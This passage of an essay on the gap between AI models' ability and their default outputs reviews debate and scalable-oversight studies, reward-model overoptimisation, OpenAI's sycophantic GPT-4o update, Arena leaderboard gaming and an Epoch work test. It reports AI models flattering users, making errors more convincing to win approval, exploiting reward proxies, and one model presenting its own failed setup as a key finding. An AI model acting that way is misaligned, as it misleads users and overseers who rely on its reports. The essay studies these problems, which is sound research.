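of the gap. If unaided people score 50%, aided people 70% and experts 90%, the help has closed half of it. Aided people should also beat the model working alone. If the model scores 75% by itself, people who reach 70% with its help have made things worse, and the researchers would have done better to let the model answer.

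Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first such test of a language model in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on specialised subjects, and questions about long stories that they didn't have time to read. They could talk to a chatbot that was often wrong. Participants using the chatbot did substantially better than either the participants or the chatbot did alone.

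So people could take what was useful from an unreliable model and reject some of the rest, with no special method. The chatbot wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though. Experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that training for approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, and a person who relies on such a model for help may become more confident in its mistakes.

Debate is meant to deal with that. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, and that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool marked whether each passage they quoted appeared in it. Every question had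 two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

| Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

People's error rate fell from 40% to 12%. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, which also used reading questions, more convincing arguments made people less accurate. The most likely explanation for this difference is that a debater faces an opponent who can quote a passage the debater left out.

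The comparison without debate is a weak test, however, because those judges had neither the story nor any argument about it, so almost any honest summary would have helped them. A harder test is to compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with AI models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. Compared with having judges answer the question alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics, where the judge lacked skill rather than information.

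This is a serious limitation because lack of skill is the harder problem. A judge can confirm whether a quotation appears in a story without understanding the rest of it, but may have no such easy way to check a step in a proof or a claim about a medicine.

Results from 2025 are mixed. Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that people judged disputed claims about Covid-19, a subject on which many already held strong views, more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing one AI adviser. People with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did. Engels and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* estimated how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher. The estimates were 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, including one about finding a hidden flaw in code.

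Debate would probably have helped the café owner. One copy of the chatbot would have praised her plan, and the other would have pointed to the missing wages and quoted the page of the forecast that should have included them. She could have checked that page herself. If both copies had shared a mistaken belief about, say, the tax on a second business, neither would have corrected the other, and she would still have needed the accountant.

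## What happens when developers optimise for votes

A reward model or AI judge takes so little compute to run that a developer can query it millions of times while training a model. Developers also test variants on Arena and train on the feedback users give by pressing buttons. Votes, or predictions of votes, then become a target for developers.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more useful detail, length is a fair guide to quality as long as nobody is aiming for length. A model trained to write long answers will soon pad them, and length will become a poor guide to quality.

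### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens when a developer trains a language model against a reward model. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

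They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model's parameters, as in RLHF. The gold score followed a different formula in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

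Here $R$ is the gold score, with the starting model's average set to zero. The distance $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the model's outputs from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly they run out. The two methods have different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

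In best-of-$n$ sampling, true quality peaks at distance $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-$n$, the distance depends only on the number of answers:

$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives:

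| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, because an extra answer can never lower the highest score. True quality peaks at around 150 answers and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

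Part of the reason is random error. If a proxy score is true quality plus noise, the highest scores will come partly from quality and partly from luck. When quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't make quality fall.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the proxy reward model is scoring answers unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They link this effect mostly to $\beta$, which shrank steadily as they made the proxy larger. More training data also helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

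Two common remedies had limits. Penalising the model for drifting from the original, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though that result may depend on the settings. Collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model during training should raise the peak, according to the formula, but it does not reduce the part of the problem that comes from noise.

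These were GPT-3 models, and a reward model took the place of people, so the exact coefficients don't apply to today's chatbots. But the rise and fall seems to be general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem in those methods.

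A developer can detect overoptimisation by having people compare versions of the model from different points in training. If the reward model's score is still rising but people no longer prefer the later versions, training has gone on too long. This works only if those people notice what the score doesn't capture.

### An update that users liked

An update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

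The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI does not separate the effects of these changes.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It usually judges such tests by thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

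Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user test had little chance of catching the fault, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback used in training. People who reward flattery with a thumbs up during training will probably do so again in the test. The testers' impressions were useful because they came from a different source. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their impressions. A specific test for sycophancy is easier to act on, and OpenAI promised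 to add one. It also promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rise in immediate approval is therefore a warning sign if sycophancy test scores or users' opinions a week later get worse. The update would have seemed to narrow the preference gap if judged only by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it widened the gap by OpenAI's own standard for how the model should behave.

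### Picking the luckiest variant

A developer can also get a higher rating without improving the model. Suppose it privately tests 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, that variant will look about 20 points better than it is.

| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the best |
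|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The luck doesn't carry over to new votes. If the site discards the votes from the private test and starts again, the overstatement disappears on average. If it pools 2,000 test votes with 2,000 new ones, about half of the overstatement remains. A rating that drops after release as new votes come in is therefore a sign of selection, especially if the developer tested many variants.

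In practice the variants usually differ, so choosing the highest-rated one also finds a model that voters prefer. This is best-of-$n$ sampling applied to whole models, with Arena's voters as the proxy. Part of the winner's higher rating is therefore genuine and will persist as new votes come in. The model may still have earned it with qualities that voters like but users don't need.

### Llama 4 Maverick

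Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. At first it seemed to be in second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported this on his blog, then corrected himself. He explains in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score of 1417 in Meta's announcement was for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

In a statement on 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving that model and added the public version to the site. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

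Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder notes that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. Voters may also have been right that the experimental version was nicer to talk to. But anyone who chose the public model because of the score of 1417 was relying on votes for the experimental one.

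An evaluator can detect this kind of tuning by giving the tested version and the public version the same prompts and comparing the answers. Large differences in length, tone or formatting suggest that the developer tuned the tested version for voters. A model that falls in rank when the site corrects for style or tone, as the experimental Maverick did, may also have been tuned this way.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

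Three weeks after the Maverick episode, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's own policies made it easier for a few large companies to optimise for votes. The study drew on about 2 million comparisons of 243 models. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified unreleased models on Chatbot Arena by asking each one who had made it, which is an approximate method. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the startup Reka on the main leaderboard, and found none from academic labs. Developers could see the results for all their variants and publish only the best.

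To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One got 1052 points and the other 1069, with four models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. Those got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Private testing also gives developers data, because they receive the prompts people send to their models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, against 3.3% for Reka's.

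Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Last month's prompts are useful to developers because people ask the same things again. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain from Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

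| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test instead of the skill the test is meant to measure. A gain on only one benchmark is a good reason to suspect overfitting, but doesn't prove it. A model can become much better at answering people's questions without learning more facts, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. A better check would be to test the same models on new open-ended prompts from people who don't use Arena. If the gain disappeared on those prompts, the model would have learned to suit the leaderboard.

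### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply that disputed most of these findings.

Arena denied that private testing had been secret, pointing out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. That is partly right. The original policy from LMSYS (2024) explained how Arena would test an unreleased model under an anonymous label and share the results privately with its developer, but the passage did not mention testing many variants at once. Arena promised to state this explicitly in future.

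Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including image models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But developers could benefit from these rules only if they knew about them, and Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice in conversations with Arena's organisers.

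The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing raises a score. The paper estimated a gain of 100 points or more. Arena replied that this estimate came from a simulation that used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena's figure looks reasonable. A score based on 3,000 votes has a random error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high.

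The revised paper estimates that choosing the best of 20 variants gains about 50 points, although a summary box still gives the older estimate of about 100 points for 10 variants. A 50-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times what random error in 3,000 votes produces. Most of that spread must therefore come from real differences between the simulated variants. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes these differences from random error and argues that finding the better variant is part of a benchmark's job. That is a good answer to the concern that ratings are statistically wrong, but it doesn't address the possibility that voters prefer the higher-scoring variant for the wrong reasons.

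Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped. With intervals that wide, two copies would typically score about 12 points apart, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer can exploit this kind of chance difference by publishing only the higher score.

Arena objected that the paper put open models' share of the data below 9% when the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in the revised paper brings the total to 38.6%.

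Arena correctly noted that the doubled win rate from training on its data was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge rather than human votes, so it doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. However, ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with Arena's. Arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said it does this to give users a better experience.

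### An independent check

Hays, Li and colleagues, all at MIT and outside the dispute, studied the question in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026). They assumed that every voter has the same tastes and that the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes correctly, conditions that suit Arena's method. They proved that even under these conditions, a developer can benefit from submitting copies of a model, provided that the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first.

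Each copy gets its own random set of votes, which gives the developer another chance at a high rank. It also slightly changes the competition for everyone else. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially in rank when their developer added one or a few copies. The study assumes that every copy appears on the leaderboard, so it doesn't cover private testing, but both practices take advantage of the same random variation in votes.

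Hays and colleagues also report that the top model on Arena beat the 20th only 58% of the time. The rating formula converts that to a lead of 56 points, so neighbouring models in the top 20 are about 3 points apart on average. A gain of 11 points, Arena's own estimate, could therefore move a model up three or four places, and the 20 points from 27 equal variants could move it up about seven. Selection can noticeably change a model's rank, as Arena's critics say, even though Arena is probably right that it barely changes the score.

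The researchers propose requiring each developer to rank its own models before the votes come in. If the votes disagree with that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 2 scores higher by chance, both receive copy 1's score, so the developer gains nothing from submitting the second copy. The method also makes the overall ranking more accurate if developers know which of their models is better.

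### What Arena has changed

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Maverick problem. A model must be publicly available to appear on the leaderboard, with a short grace period for models about to be released. During that period, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

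As late as April 2026, Arena let developers choose a system prompt (a standing instruction that shapes every answer) for their public models on the site. That would be an easy way to tune a model for voters. The option no longer appears in Arena's policy.

Arena has done less about selection. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Developers may still test as many variants as the site can handle, and may withdraw one without publishing its score. Arena does mark a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has enough new ones. Dropping the old votes would be safer, and Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards, although it didn't log the reason.

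In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. Arena now releases only a fraction of them, so outsiders can't compare a model's results before and after its release. That comparison is the most direct way to find out how much selection has helped the model.

### Who pays Arena

Arena was only just becoming a company when Singh and colleagues published their criticism. It launched its paid evaluation service in September 2025 and raised $150 million the following January. Its annualised revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring, so Arena needs its customers, including the developers it ranks, to keep using it.

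Arena bases its case for neutrality partly on its design. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, and the code that turns votes into ratings is public. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos describes the site he runs as "a free and independent platform" that its users help to sustain by voting. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, because its customers compete with each other and a ranking that favoured one of them would be worth little to the rest.

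These are reasonable arguments against the suspicion that developers can buy a higher rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out before the paid service and was about access and disclosure, not altered votes. But even a completely honest Arena would have a conflict of interest over how much private testing to allow. It sells developers evaluations that help them improve their models, which will then be better at winning votes whether or not they are better for users. A strict limit on private variants would make the public ranking more trustworthy but could restrict what Arena's customers pay for.

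## Whether preference scores show more than capability

Even if no developer tuned its models for votes and every Arena rating were exact, a model could lose a vote either because it was unable to write the better answer or because it was able to but wrote something else. Voters can't tell which, because they see the same answer in both cases.

Write $C$ for the rating a model would get if it always gave its best possible output, $G$ for its preference gap in rating points, and $D = C - G$ for the rating its ordinary outputs get. For two models,

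$$D_1 - D_2 = (C_1 - C_2) - (G_1 - G_2).$$

Votes estimate only the difference between two models' preference scores. If model 1 leads by 50 points, it could be 50 points more capable with the same gap, or equally capable with a gap 50 points smaller. It could also be 100 points more capable with a gap 50 points larger. More votes would make the 50-point estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem, which means that even unlimited data would fit more than one answer.

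A gap that all models share equally does not show up in leaderboard comparisons. If every model on a leaderboard fell 80 points short of its best, the differences between their ratings would be the same as if none did.

Researchers therefore need an estimate of capability that doesn't come from votes. Capability benchmarks are the usual source.

### What a correlation leaves over

The obvious test is to compare models' preference ratings with their general capability scores and see how much of the variance in ratings the scores fail to explain. The square of the correlation between the two is the share of the variance a straight-line prediction from the scores can explain. If the correlation is 0.9, the scores explain 81% of the variance and leave 19% unexplained.

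It is tempting to call that 19% the preference gap, but several other things produce it too. Suppose the ratings on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 50 points. Their variance is 2,500, and 19% of that is 475. With invented but plausible sizes for the other causes, the 475 could break down like this:

| Cause | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise in the votes | 5 points | 25 | 1% |
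| Style | 15 points | 225 | 9% |
| Abilities that the capability score measures badly | 11 points | 121 | 5% |
| Differences in the preference gap | 10 points | 104 | 4% |

This assumes the causes are unrelated to each other and to capability. Only the sampling noise is easy to calculate. Style control gives a rough figure for style. The split between the last two rows is mostly guesswork, because a model that disappoints voters may lack an ability the benchmarks don't test.

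The 81% isn't free of gaps either. Take four invented models whose gaps grow with their capability:

| | Tasks it can do well | Gap | Tasks it does well by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Model L | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Model M | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Model N | 90 | 20 | 70 |

Capability and default performance have a correlation of 1 here, so capability explains all the variation in performance. Yet model N still fails 20 tasks it could have done. This pattern is plausible because the effect of buggy examples on Codex also grew with model size.

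So neither a high nor a low correlation shows whether the gaps are large. The test is better suited to the narrower question of whether a rising preference score is evidence of anything beyond rising capability.

### How closely preference scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ask whether scores on benchmarks that researchers present as measures of AI safety show more than capability. The title is their word for passing off an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

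They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale. Then they computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. They repeated this comparison with the amount of computing power used in training in place of the capability score, for the 21 models where they knew or could estimate it.

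| Preference benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that alignment evaluations largely measure capability and computing power, and that developers can raise their scores on them without making a model safer. One explanation they discuss is that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model towards what people prefer partly means training it to be smarter.

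The conclusion is convincing for MT-Bench but too strong for Arena. Each should be compared with how closely an ordinary capability benchmark follows the combined score, not with how closely two capability benchmarks follow each other. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.675 on average, so a typical one should correlate at about 0.8 with a combination of the other eleven. MT-Bench matches that, but Arena is well below it at 0.621, which means capability accounts for only 39% of the variance in Arena ranks. With 26 models, though, the 95% interval for Arena's correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, so the difference between the two preference benchmarks could be due to chance.

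If it isn't chance, there are two possible explanations that don't involve a preference gap. MT-Bench uses an AI judge, which may detect errors that voters miss, and Arena's ratings at the time were not yet adjusted for length and formatting.

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) found an even closer link between capability and preference. They paid 2,104 people to compare Meta's Llama 2 Chat models with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then correlated the results in 55 categories, such as coding and recommendations, with the models' scores on 160 standard benchmarks.

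Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human judgements. The researchers also fitted a formula to all but one of the models and used it to predict the human judgements of the remaining model. The predictions were mostly close.

The weakness is that the study used only four models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. If two scores are normally distributed and unrelated, four models are equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1, so one in ten correlations will be above 0.9 or below −0.9. These four models also differed mainly in size, so scores that improve with size will correlate with each other. Correlations across four models can never have more than three underlying dimensions, so three would always have been enough to describe the whole table, although Schaeffer and colleagues read meaning into this result. They do warn against relying too much on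 their predictions.

The exceptions are more relevant to the preference gap. In three categories, people's judgements got worse as benchmark scores rose: safety, prompts designed to draw out dishonest answers, and prompts designed to draw out harmful ones. The researchers suggest that a more capable model may be easier to lead into such answers. The large model could presumably have refused at least as well as the small one, so this is the pattern a preference gap would produce. Four models are too few to establish the pattern, but an average over all categories would have hidden it. In two more categories, language assistance and open question answering, people's judgements had no clear relation to scores on most benchmarks.

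In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) conclude nearly the opposite. They plotted models' Arena ratings beside their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out an abstract rule from a few examples. Models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily better liked. They conclude that tests of "intelligence" poorly predict what people want from a model, and that researchers should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs.

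### Why the results differ

The choice of test explains a good part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues combined 12 benchmarks, so the peculiarities of each one partly cancelled out. ARC-AGI uses a single kind of puzzle, which people rarely ask chatbots to solve. A weak link between ARC-AGI scores and votes may only mean that the puzzles require different abilities from the tasks people usually give chatbots.

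The range of models also matters. Ren and colleagues included everything from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and voters need no help to see which of those writes better. Suppose the correlation is $r$ across all models, and someone repeats the test on a group whose capability scores vary only $u$ times as much. If everything else stays the same, the new correlation is

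$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}.$$

| Spread of capability compared with the full range | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.38 |

A study of all models and a study of the leading ones can therefore report correlations of 0.90 and 0.38 even if voters and models behave identically in both. In the example with a standard deviation of 50 points, the part of the ratings that capability doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 22 points in every row. The part it does explain shrinks from 45 points across all models to 9 among the leading ones. For someone choosing between the top few models, most of the difference in ratings therefore comes from something other than general capability, which may be style.

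Timing may also matter. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 date from 2023, and *Safetywashing* appeared in July 2024. By 2025 developers were tuning models specifically for votes, as Meta did with the experimental Maverick, and this should weaken the link between votes and general ability. None of the three studies tests this. A test would require the same benchmarks and the same range of models in each year.

### Choosing the benchmark questions that predict preferences

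If voters care about some abilities more than others, a capability score that counts every question equally will predict their choices badly. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to fix this with a method called BenchAlign. It gives each benchmark question a weight and scores model $i$ with

$$s_i = \sum_m w_m\, x_{i,m},$$

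where $x_{i,m}$ is the model's result on question $m$. To find the weights, the researchers used the same loss that trains a reward model, with pairs of models in place of pairs of answers.

The researchers had results for 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. They learned the weights on smaller models and tested the new ranking on larger ones. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlations with the target preferences were:

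| Target | All questions equal | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The "preferences" are scores that three reward models, ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA, gave to each tested model's answers on a separate benchmark, not votes from people. The results therefore show that capability tests can predict a reward model's scores, which include that reward model's mistakes.

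In the second row, GPT2's preferences were almost unrelated to the ordinary benchmark average, and reweighting the questions hardly beat picking the best task. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that BenchAlign works only with benchmarks that already correlate positively with the target.

It also needs a lot of data. The best results took about 5,000 questions, or 1,500 if an existing method selected them, and roughly 1,000 models. Groups of about 20 models sometimes did just as well, but the researchers found those groups by trial and error and could not work out how to pick a good one in advance.

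The first row shows how the correlation test can mislead. With equal weights, capability accounts for about 2% of the variance in ranks, but with BenchAlign's weights it accounts for half. Treating the remaining 98% in the first case as a preference gap would have been a serious mistake, because much of it came from giving the wrong questions too much weight.

Better weights don't settle whether preference scores show more than capability, however, because a question can predict preferences without testing anything people want. Suppose developers who train their models to flatter also tend to neglect arithmetic. Arithmetic questions would then get a high weight when the target is honesty, and the reweighted capability score would partly measure flattery. The variance left unexplained by capability would then be too small. With 21,065 questions to choose from, such accidents could easily occur,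 and the correlations would not reveal them.

### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

Comparing two models with similar capability scores avoids some of these problems, and Epoch AI has published such a comparison. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab explains. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of this index.

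*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but neither fully met the standard on any task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the percentages using an earlier round from October. A score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfies, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Models may satisfy the easy items and fail the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done. Every piece of work at that level would have gone back for revision.

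In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. They were also close on the index, where Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put them at 164 and 166. So a near-tie on the index accompanied a tie at work in October and a 17-point difference in November.

Chance could account for some of that. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had as many, and the difference between two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval would be the average difference plus or minus about 17 points. The result would then be borderline statistically significant.

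Another likely cause is that models with the same total score can have different strengths. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch's work doesn't require much advanced mathematics. It does involve graphic design and deciding which finding matters, which probably count for little in the index because they are hard to test with an answer key.

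Part of the difference may be a preference gap. In October, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A system that good at mathematics could probably have found the mistake if asked to check the setup for errors. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read easily, although it had many examples of Epoch's simpler style. Hong also found that models tended to rely on their first attempts, so they fell short of what they could do when a second attempt would have been better.

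The scores can't show how much of the 17 points has this cause. Epoch could find out by running both models again with instructions to check the setup, revise the draft and compare it with the examples. If GPT-6.2 Astra caught up, its lower score was mostly due to a preference gap. If the difference remained, a lack of ability would be more likely, though a better prompt might still help.

### Comparing a model with itself

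That rerun is an instance of a more general design. Raters compare a model's ordinary output with the best output anyone can get from the same model. Both come from one system, so a difference in capability between two models can't explain the result. The design can also reveal a gap that all models share. It has five steps:

1. Collect several hundred prompts from real use and set some aside for choosing the elicitation method.
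2. On the prompts set aside, try many instructions, sampling methods and tools, and keep whichever works best. The instructions may say "check your work" but may not contain facts about the task.
3. On the remaining prompts, run the model once as ordinary users get it and once with the chosen method.
4. Show raters both outputs without labels, in random order, and give them time and help to check the content.
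5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with an instruction that asks only for better presentation.

Suppose raters prefer the elicited output on 50% of prompts and the ordinary one on 20%, and call the rest ties, for a net preference of 30 points. Random choices add equally to both sides on average, so they cancel out. If the presentation instruction by itself produces a net preference of 10 points, about a third of the total may come from style. It helps to know this, but those 10 points still belong to the gap if people want tidier answers.

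Step 2 sets prompts aside because the gap would come out too large if the researchers chose the method and measured it on the same prompts. Luck inflates developers' scores in the same way when they publish the best of many variants.

Researchers can also test the condition that the model can tell what the user wants. They can show the model its default and elicited outputs and ask which one the user would prefer. If it reliably picks the elicited output, it could recognise the better answer but didn't give it by default.

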